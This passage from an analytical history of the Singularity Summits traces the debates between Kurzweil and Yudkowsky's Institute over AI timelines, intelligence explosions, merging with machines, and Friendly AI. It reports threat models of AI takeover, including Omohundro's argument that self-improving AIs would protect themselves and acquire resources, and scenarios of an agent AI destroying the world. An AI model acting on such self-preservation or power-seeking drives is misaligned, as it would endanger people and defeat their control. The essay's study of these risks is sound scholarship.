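The second day's talk, "Critics of the Singularity", was better organised. Kris Notaro covered it for Hughes's think tank and was friendlier. Notaro (2009), *Singularity Summit Coverage*, reports that Kurzweil began by claiming that evolution wired human brains to expect linear change. He conceded that exponential growth can't continue forever, because resources would run out, but argued, as in the book, that a new method of computing will take over. He mentioned research on three-dimensional, self-organising circuits that could in theory reach trillions of times the power of the brain. To people who thought software was lagging behind hardware, he said that if every AI program stopped tomorrow,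 cash machines and transport would stop too, which had not been true a few years earlier.

In other replies that The New Atlantis recorded, Kurzweil listed things computers now did that critics had once said they never could. He also said that people stop being impressed by an achievement as soon as they understand how it works. The blogger thought both points were fair. They work as a reply to critics who simply find machine intelligence unbelievable, but not to critics who believe in it and expect it in 2090.

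Kurzweil also responded to Bill Joy's proposal that researchers give up the most dangerous technologies altogether. He objected that the world would lose the benefits, that only a totalitarian government could enforce the ban, and that the work would continue underground. The last two objections are in tension, because if research continues underground, even a harsh government has failed to enforce the ban. Underground research is also usually slower, and someone worried about safety might welcome the delay.

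The audience loved the speech, but the blogger complained mainly that Kurzweil chose easy targets and never engaged "the smartest critics at the highest level". This is a little unfair, since Kurzweil had tried to answer Chalmers the day before and Horgan the year before that. But much of the material did come from his book, and the blogger quoted a Twitter user who was starting to think he could repeat the speech word for word.

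### 2010: how many lines of code is a brain?

One of the replies Notaro recorded in 2009 caused a public row a year later. Kurzweil said Horgan believed that simulating the brain would take trillions of lines of computer code. Kurzweil thought the number was much smaller, because DNA and the cerebral cortex are full of repetition. By then he was writing a book with the working title *How the Mind Works and How To Build One*, and in August 2010 he gave a talk in San Francisco called "The mind and how to build one".

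Press reports of the talk included Kurzweil's estimate of how much genetic information is devoted to the brain. The human genome has about three billion letters, each of which takes two bits to record, so it holds roughly 750 million bytes. Much of it is repetitive, and Kurzweil reckoned that lossless compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He assigned half of that, 25 million bytes, to the brain. At 25 bytes a line, this is about a million lines of code, or a millionth of what he said Horgan had in mind.

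The biologist PZ Myers read about this and attacked it in a post that Gizmodo carried, calling the premise "utterly false". He wrote that the genome contains molecular tools and some conditional logic for using them, not the design of the brain, which emerges during development as cells interact with one another and their surroundings. He added that biologists understand only a tiny fraction of those interactions. Myers was also disappointed that the neuroscientist Terry Sejnowski, another speaker that year, went along with the estimate.

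Kurzweil answered that he had never proposed to build a brain by reading the genome. He said the estimate was one of several arguments that the brain's design is simpler than some theorists think, and that it came from information theory, which Myers "obviously does not understand". In *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain* (Freethought Blogs, 2010), Myers replied that he thought he understood it better than Kurzweil did. He argued that a seed of information starts a process, and the activity that follows keeps adding more information.

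Kurzweil and Myers were each partly right. If we don't count the information in the cell's machinery and the laws of chemistry, the genome does limit how much inherited information a newborn brain can contain. Any information that development adds must come from outside the genome. But a short description can be extremely hard to use. The rules of chess fit on a page, yet nobody can work out perfect play from them. A programmer who started from the genome would have to simulate the chemistry of a growing embryo, which Myers said biologists barely understood. Otherwise, researchers would have to discover the brain's principles for themselves, and the length of the finished program is a poor guide to how long that would take.

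So the estimate works against Horgan's trillions and leaves the date of 2029 where it was.

### 2011 and 2012

In New York in 2011, Kurzweil gave a talk called "From Eliza to Watson to passing the Turing Test". ELIZA was a simple chatbot of the 1960s, and Watson was the IBM system that had beaten two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that February. Ken Jennings, one of the two champions, and David Ferrucci, who led the Watson team, also spoke at that Summit. In 2012, at the last Summit, Kurzweil's talk was called "How to Create a Mind". His book on the brain eventually appeared under the same title, and by late November he was discussing it on the Boston radio station WBUR (2012).

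Kurzweil's forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 has done well. *AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reports a study published in 2026 in which judges holding short conversations took the language model GPT-4.5 for the human 73 percent of the time, compared with 23 percent for ELIZA. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot, 2025) had called claims that a machine had passed premature, after a test without a time limit in which only one participant misidentified the machine. But *Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) then reported games of 30 to 100 minutes in Finnish, in which the judges' final verdicts on ChatGPT 5.2 were 17 right, 16 wrong and 3 undecided. Kurzweil's bet on the forecast with the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor, which has its own rules, is still open. Forecasters answering the question *Before 2030,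 will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett, 2020) put his chance of winning at 85 percent.

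## Where did Kurzweil and the Institute's researchers disagree, and what came of sharing a stage?

Kurzweil and Yudkowsky both expected machines to surpass human intelligence within decades, but they disagreed about how suddenly it would happen and what would keep people safe afterwards. In a talk at the 2007 Summit, Yudkowsky sorted believers in the Singularity into three schools. His essay on the same subject, published that month, separates each school's modest "core" claim from its bolder "strong" claim.

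| School | Core claim | Strong claim | Advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerating Change | Technology feeds on itself, so change speeds up | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies, including AI, fairly precisely | Ray Kurzweil, John Smart |
| Event Horizon | Technology will soon improve on human intelligence, and the future will then be stranger than most science fiction | Nobody can predict what happens after that | Vernor Vinge |
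| Intelligence Explosion | Smarter minds can design still smarter ones | Each improvement sets off more than one further improvement on average, and intelligence surges far past the human level | I. J. Good, Eliezer Yudkowsky |

According to Yudkowsky (2007), the core claims support each other but the strong claims tend to conflict. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. That forecaster contradicts both Vinge, who thinks that period is unpredictable, and Good, whose theory implies that progress would by then be much faster than under Moore's law. Kurzweil had described the world of 2099 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, so he was probably the target.

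Vinge's strong claim is also a problem for Yudkowsky. If nobody can predict anything about a superintelligence, nobody can predict that it will keep the goals its designers gave it, so there is little point in working on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky needs a middle position, and a reasonable one is that people can predict some outcomes without predicting the actions that lead to them. For example, a weak chess player can't say where a chess computer will move next but can say that it will probably win.

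### A year's thinking in 31 seconds

Yudkowsky gave the 2007 audience a reason to distrust the old curves. According to Bailey, he compared the speed of brains with the speed of computers and imagined a mind running a million times faster than a human one. Such a mind would do a year of human thinking in about 31 seconds.

Kurzweil's graphs plot computing power against calendar years, and people thinking at human speed did the work behind every point. Suppose each doubling takes a year, all of it spent thinking. Designers who think a million times faster would then need about half a minute per doubling, and the thirty doublings that Kurzweil spread over thirty years would take less than 16 minutes.

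But nobody can build a chip factory in half a minute. If thinking takes up 90 percent of the year and building and testing take the rest, the fast designers need about five weeks for each doubling and three years for thirty doublings. If thinking takes up only half the year, they need six months for each doubling and fifteen years for thirty. This happens to be the pace Kurzweil needs to get from his estimate for 2030 to his Singularity in 2045. So his date is compatible with very fast machine minds if about half of the work can't be sped up.

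The writer Kevin Kelly made a version of this objection in his essay "Thinkism", arguing that research often has to wait for slow processes such as cell metabolism, however clever the researcher is. According to the Singularity Institute newsletter announcing the Summit's sale, Michael Anissimov, the Institute's media director, replied that a smarter mind could break problems into parts and run many experiments at once. Kelly's point is strong for medicine, where researchers have to wait to see whether patients live longer, but much weaker for AI research, where most experiments are computations.

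Kurzweil's own price forecasts also make a long delay hard to defend. He expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of a human brain by 2020. If the price then halved every year, the same power would cost about $2 in 2029, when he expected a machine to pass the Turing test. The hardware for a million such machines, or perhaps for one that thinks a million times faster, would cost about $2 million.

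Luke Muehlhauser called this kind of situation a "computing overhang". His *Reply to Holden on The Singularity Institute* (2012) describes a world that goes from one autonomous AI to ten billion as fast as the software can be copied, without any intelligence explosion. Kurzweil could answer that a million mediocre researchers don't add up to one good one, as in his example of the shoppers at the mall. But he would have to explain why it should take sixteen years to get from a mediocre machine to a good one.

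In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky used a number, *k*, to explain whether self-improvement would take off at all. An AI makes an improvement, becomes smarter, and then finds new improvements *k* times as large. If *k* stays at 0.9, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds ten times the first improvement. If *k* stays at 1.1, the total after fifty rounds is about 1,160 times the first improvement and still growing.

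Yudkowsky's main evidence that *k* could stay above 1 comes from evolution. Human ancestors did not need exponentially larger brains than chimpanzees to become far more capable, so improvements near the human level seem to have brought large gains. That is some evidence, but natural selection was not redesigning itself, and a machine might use up the easy improvements quickly. *k* also doesn't measure speed. With *k* at 1.1 and a year for each round, progress would grow by ten percent a year, which is a soft takeoff. A sudden explosion would require both a high *k* and short rounds.

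### Can anyone put a date on it?

Yudkowsky told Horgan that Moore's law can't be used to predict when AI will arrive, because AI is a software problem. He cared about when AI would become capable of strong self-improvement, and nobody had a graph of progress toward that point. He concluded that forecasters should be very unsure, not that AI was far away. At the 2012 Summit, Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute gave similar advice, based on a study with Kaj Sotala of the Singularity Institute. They looked at 95 predictions and found that experts did no better than anyone else and that forecasts clustered 15 to 25 years ahead. An error in the dataset later undermined those findings, so the case for wide uncertainty has to rest on the argument about software.

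Kurzweil has the stronger case in this part of the dispute so far, because his forecast that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2029 has held up well. Someone who followed Yudkowsky's advice would have had no particular reason to expect this by then.

But Yudkowsky was closer to right about how AI would be built. Kurzweil expected engineers to get the software from brain scans. Yudkowsky thought the first strong AIs would be based on neuroscience no more than the first aeroplanes were based on birds. The language models that now pass for human in short conversations learned mainly from text. Kurzweil could still be right about the date, but his argument for safety depends on AI being built from brain scans.

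### Merge with the machines, or choose their goals?

Kurzweil's answer to the danger was for people to join the machines. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) predicted an "intimate merger" of human and machine intelligence, which would mean people did not have to control a rival species of machine. This answer is attractive because anyone who gains a faster memory or a better sense of direction from an implant is still the same person with the same attachments, and a world full of such people would have no single AI whose mistakes could ruin everything.

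Yudkowsky doubted that merging would come first. He told Horgan that engineers could only begin to put a robotic exoskeleton on a horse a century after the first cars, and that a car would still be faster. Improving an evolved brain is probably harder than building a new machine, because the engineer has to work around everything already there and can't easily test on people. If the machines come first, merging can't protect anyone from them.

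The goals of the first self-improving AI then matter a great deal. In a short 2007 talk, Yudkowsky asked his listeners to picture a space of all possible minds, with every human inside one small dot. "AI" means everything outside the dot, so asking what "an AI" will do makes little sense. One AI might cure diseases and another might wipe out humanity, depending on how their makers built them. He thought the result of an intelligence explosion would depend on "exactly what kind of minds go through the tipping point".

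He thought giving a machine today's values would not be enough. Bailey records him asking the 2007 Summit what values the ancient Greeks might have built into their AIs. Those AIs would presumably have vetoed a civilisation that outlawed slavery and gave women rights. The example is also a problem for Kurzweil's hope that AI will reflect our values because it will be us. Merging with machines would preserve our mistakes too, though the people who merged could still change their minds.

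Speakers at that year's Summit discussed risk a good deal. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that self-improving AIs would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources, whatever their other goals, which could make them dangerous competitors. James Hughes suggested that governments might have to own such machines, as they own nuclear weapons. Bailey's report covers Kurzweil's remarks on dates, computing and GDP, but it includes no exchange on risk between him and Yudkowsky, although the two took part in the same dialogue.

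According to *The future cometh* (2011), someone at a 2011 press conference in New York asked Kurzweil what would happen to biological drives as minds merge with machines. He replied that people have a remarkable ability to redirect their drives, largely into innovation. That may be true of people, but we can't infer from it what a machine that never had human drives would want.

His more practical argument was that safety comes from gradual change, open institutions and many competing developers. Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell independently reached a similar view. In his May 2012 critique, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he argued that complex plans usually fail without feedback. He thought that even if a hundred brilliant people checked a proof that an AI was Friendly, the chance of disaster when it was switched on would exceed 90 percent. He preferred "tool" AI that works like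 Google Maps, which calculates the best route and shows it to the user, who decides whether to take it.

This is a serious objection to Yudkowsky's programme, and Muehlhauser conceded that Friendly AI was very hard. He answered that agents are more powerful than tools, so somebody will want to build them. Even if six careful teams stopped at tools, a seventh could build an agent and destroy the world. Kurzweil's reliance on the market has the same problem, because competition rewards the seventh team. But Karnofsky's point about feedback still holds, because a team that has to be right the first time is in a bad position, even if it has no better option.

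Muehlhauser also denied that the Institute's case depended on a hard takeoff. He argued that machines will eventually do most tasks and will not necessarily do what people like. Research can improve the odds, he said, but it should start now because it may take a long time. Someone could accept this argument and almost everything in Kurzweil's forecast. Muehlhauser himself cited *The Singularity Is Near*, among other sources, for the premise that there is plenty of room for intelligence above the human level.

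### What the Institute gained

From the first Summit, held at Stanford in 2006, the people who came to hear Kurzweil also heard about the dangers. Nick Bostrom spoke there about existential risks, including engineered weapons, a repressive world government and "badly programmed superintelligence". Kurzweil had asked in his keynote whether the takeoff would be hard or soft. Bostrom said that the danger was easier to see with a very rapid takeoff but could exist in a softer one too (*Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed*, Bostrom, 2007).

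Bostrom had earlier put the risk of an existential disaster at 25 percent, though he admitted that such numbers were to some extent "grabbed from a hat". He was more persuasive on why people neglect the subject. He told the philanthropists in the room about an experiment in which people offered on average $80 to save 2,000 birds from oil ponds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000. He suggested they consider Friendly AI research, among other things.

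MIRI lists Yudkowsky in nine sessions over the seven years, only one fewer than Kurzweil, including talks on the intelligence explosion in 2006 and on open problems in Friendly AI in 2011. In 2009 his colleague Anna Salamon tried to show how far intelligence might exceed the human range by describing AIXI, an idealised mathematical reasoner that could work out the laws of physics from a video clip of the auditorium.

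Muehlhauser credited the Summit with bringing in people who later made significant contributions. He named Tomer Kagan, who became a donor and board member, and David Chalmers, who wrote two papers on the Singularity. These examples are better evidence than attendance figures, but two is a small number for a conference that regularly drew over 800 people. Muehlhauser also credited Yudkowsky's online essays on rationality and his Harry Potter fan fiction, and gave no figures for how many supporters came from each source. The Summit clearly helped to build the Institute's community, but it is unknown how large that community would have been without it.

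Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg both spoke at the Summit in August 2010, the year they co-founded the AI company DeepMind. Hassabis talked about combining neuroscience with machine learning, and Legg about measuring intelligence. Legg also sat on a panel with Yudkowsky. Peter Thiel, the Institute's largest donor, became an early investor in DeepMind. The Summit put the founders in his circle when they were starting the company, but we can't tell from a list of speakers who introduced whom, and nothing in it connects Kurzweil with the investment. If the Summit helped DeepMind get started, its effect on AI risk is also hard to judge, because the founders took the risk seriously but also sped up AI progress.

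The Summit also interested at least one sceptic of the Institute. In June 2010, Karnofsky wrote for GiveWell (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and benefits and that it was a shame so many people laughed the subject off. He did not think the Institute was a good place to give money, but he planned to attend the Summit and encouraged interested readers to go.

### What it cost

Outsiders often treated Kurzweil and the Institute as one movement. Even Horgan, who debated Kurzweil at the 2008 Summit and so was better informed than most people, made this mistake. He interviewed Yudkowsky that year and later admitted that the interview had gone badly because he assumed Yudkowsky was a disciple of Kurzweil.

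The Summit was not the only cause of this. In April 2006, a month before the first one, a commenter named Kip Werking wrote on Fight Aging! that the Institute's members seemed far too confident of a good outcome. Anissimov replied that everyone was "horribly afraid" of a disaster. Tyler Emerson added that the idea of optimism about the Singularity was foreign to him. Werking then quoted the Institute's stated purpose from its own website, "to accelerate the arrival of the Singularity". Emerson conceded that some of the site was four or five years out of date.

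Werking had a good case. The Institute had changed its mind about the danger but left its older, enthusiastic writing online, and its name included a word that Kurzweil's book had just made famous. Putting Kurzweil at the top of the programme every year made the confusion harder to clear up.

Sharing a stage also did less for the Institute's credibility than it might have hoped. In his February 2011 interview with the staff, Karnofsky said that many impressive people were loosely connected with the Institute, for example as Summit speakers, but that few endorsed its mission. The staff named Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as two who did. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days around the Bay Area looking for a good rebuttal to the Institute's ideas and found none. He later spoke at the last two Summits.

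Karnofsky wrote in his 2012 critique that people had also pointed him to Kurzweil, but that he had seen no statement from either Thiel or Kurzweil agreeing with the Institute's specific views. After watching both at Summits, he wrote, "my impression is that they disagree". Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with the belief that advanced AI will be catastrophic by default. Kurzweil seemed to think that safety came from transparency and strong institutions. Karnofsky agreed with what he had heard from both men, and suspected that they supported the Institute for the sake of the Summit or to encourage interest in ambitious technology.

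Muehlhauser accepted that the Institute generally lacked impressive endorsements and said that, as far as he knew, it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He thought it more impressive that the leading AI textbook discussed Friendly AI over several pages. He didn't dispute the description of Kurzweil, and even quoted Yudkowsky's remark that for Kurzweil "the obvious solution is merging humans and AIs". Kurzweil was the Institute's best-known supporter, and after it had spent six years presenting him to the public, a potential funder who looked closely learned that his view differed from the Institute's.

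JoshuaFox went further and called the Summit "always off-topic" for the Institute. Speakers talked about whatever technology interested them, and in his view their presence tacitly endorsed the Institute's seriousness, if not its views. A commenter on his post found it bizarre to give stage time to people who didn't really agree with the Institute, and expected to donate more now that it had sold the conference.

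Fox's "always" is too strong, since the 2007 programme was largely about AI and included talks on Friendly AI, machine ethics and self-improving systems. But the description fits other years well. Yudkowsky isn't on the 2008 programme, and of the 24 sessions MIRI lists for 2011, only his has Friendly AI in its title. Others were about regenerative medicine, swarms of robots and the economic crisis. A narrower conference would have explained the Institute's ideas better, though probably to a much smaller audience.

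### Where they stand now

In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil repeats his forecasts of human-level AI by 2029 and a Singularity in 2045. In its chapter on the dangers, he discusses technical work on aligning AI with human goals and remains cautiously optimistic. In 2023 he declined to sign an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He argued that those who paused could fall behind those who didn't, and that AI had great benefits for medicine and other fields. The New Atlantis reported that he had opened his reply to critics at the 2009 Summit by claiming that "exponentially growing technologies" would save us if everything was going wrong.

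MIRI has become much more pessimistic. It sold the Summit to concentrate on research, but by the time of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it had returned to addressing the public, focusing on policy and outreach. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that building superhuman AI with anything like present methods would by default lead to human extinction, and they want governments to agree to stop its development. In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, someone replying on MIRI's behalf described the book and its publicity as something the organisation had never tried.

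Kurzweil still expects people to merge with AI by connecting their brains to computers in the 2030s. On his timetable, machines reach the human level before the merger begins, and until then people would have to rely on the goals that developers had given the machines.
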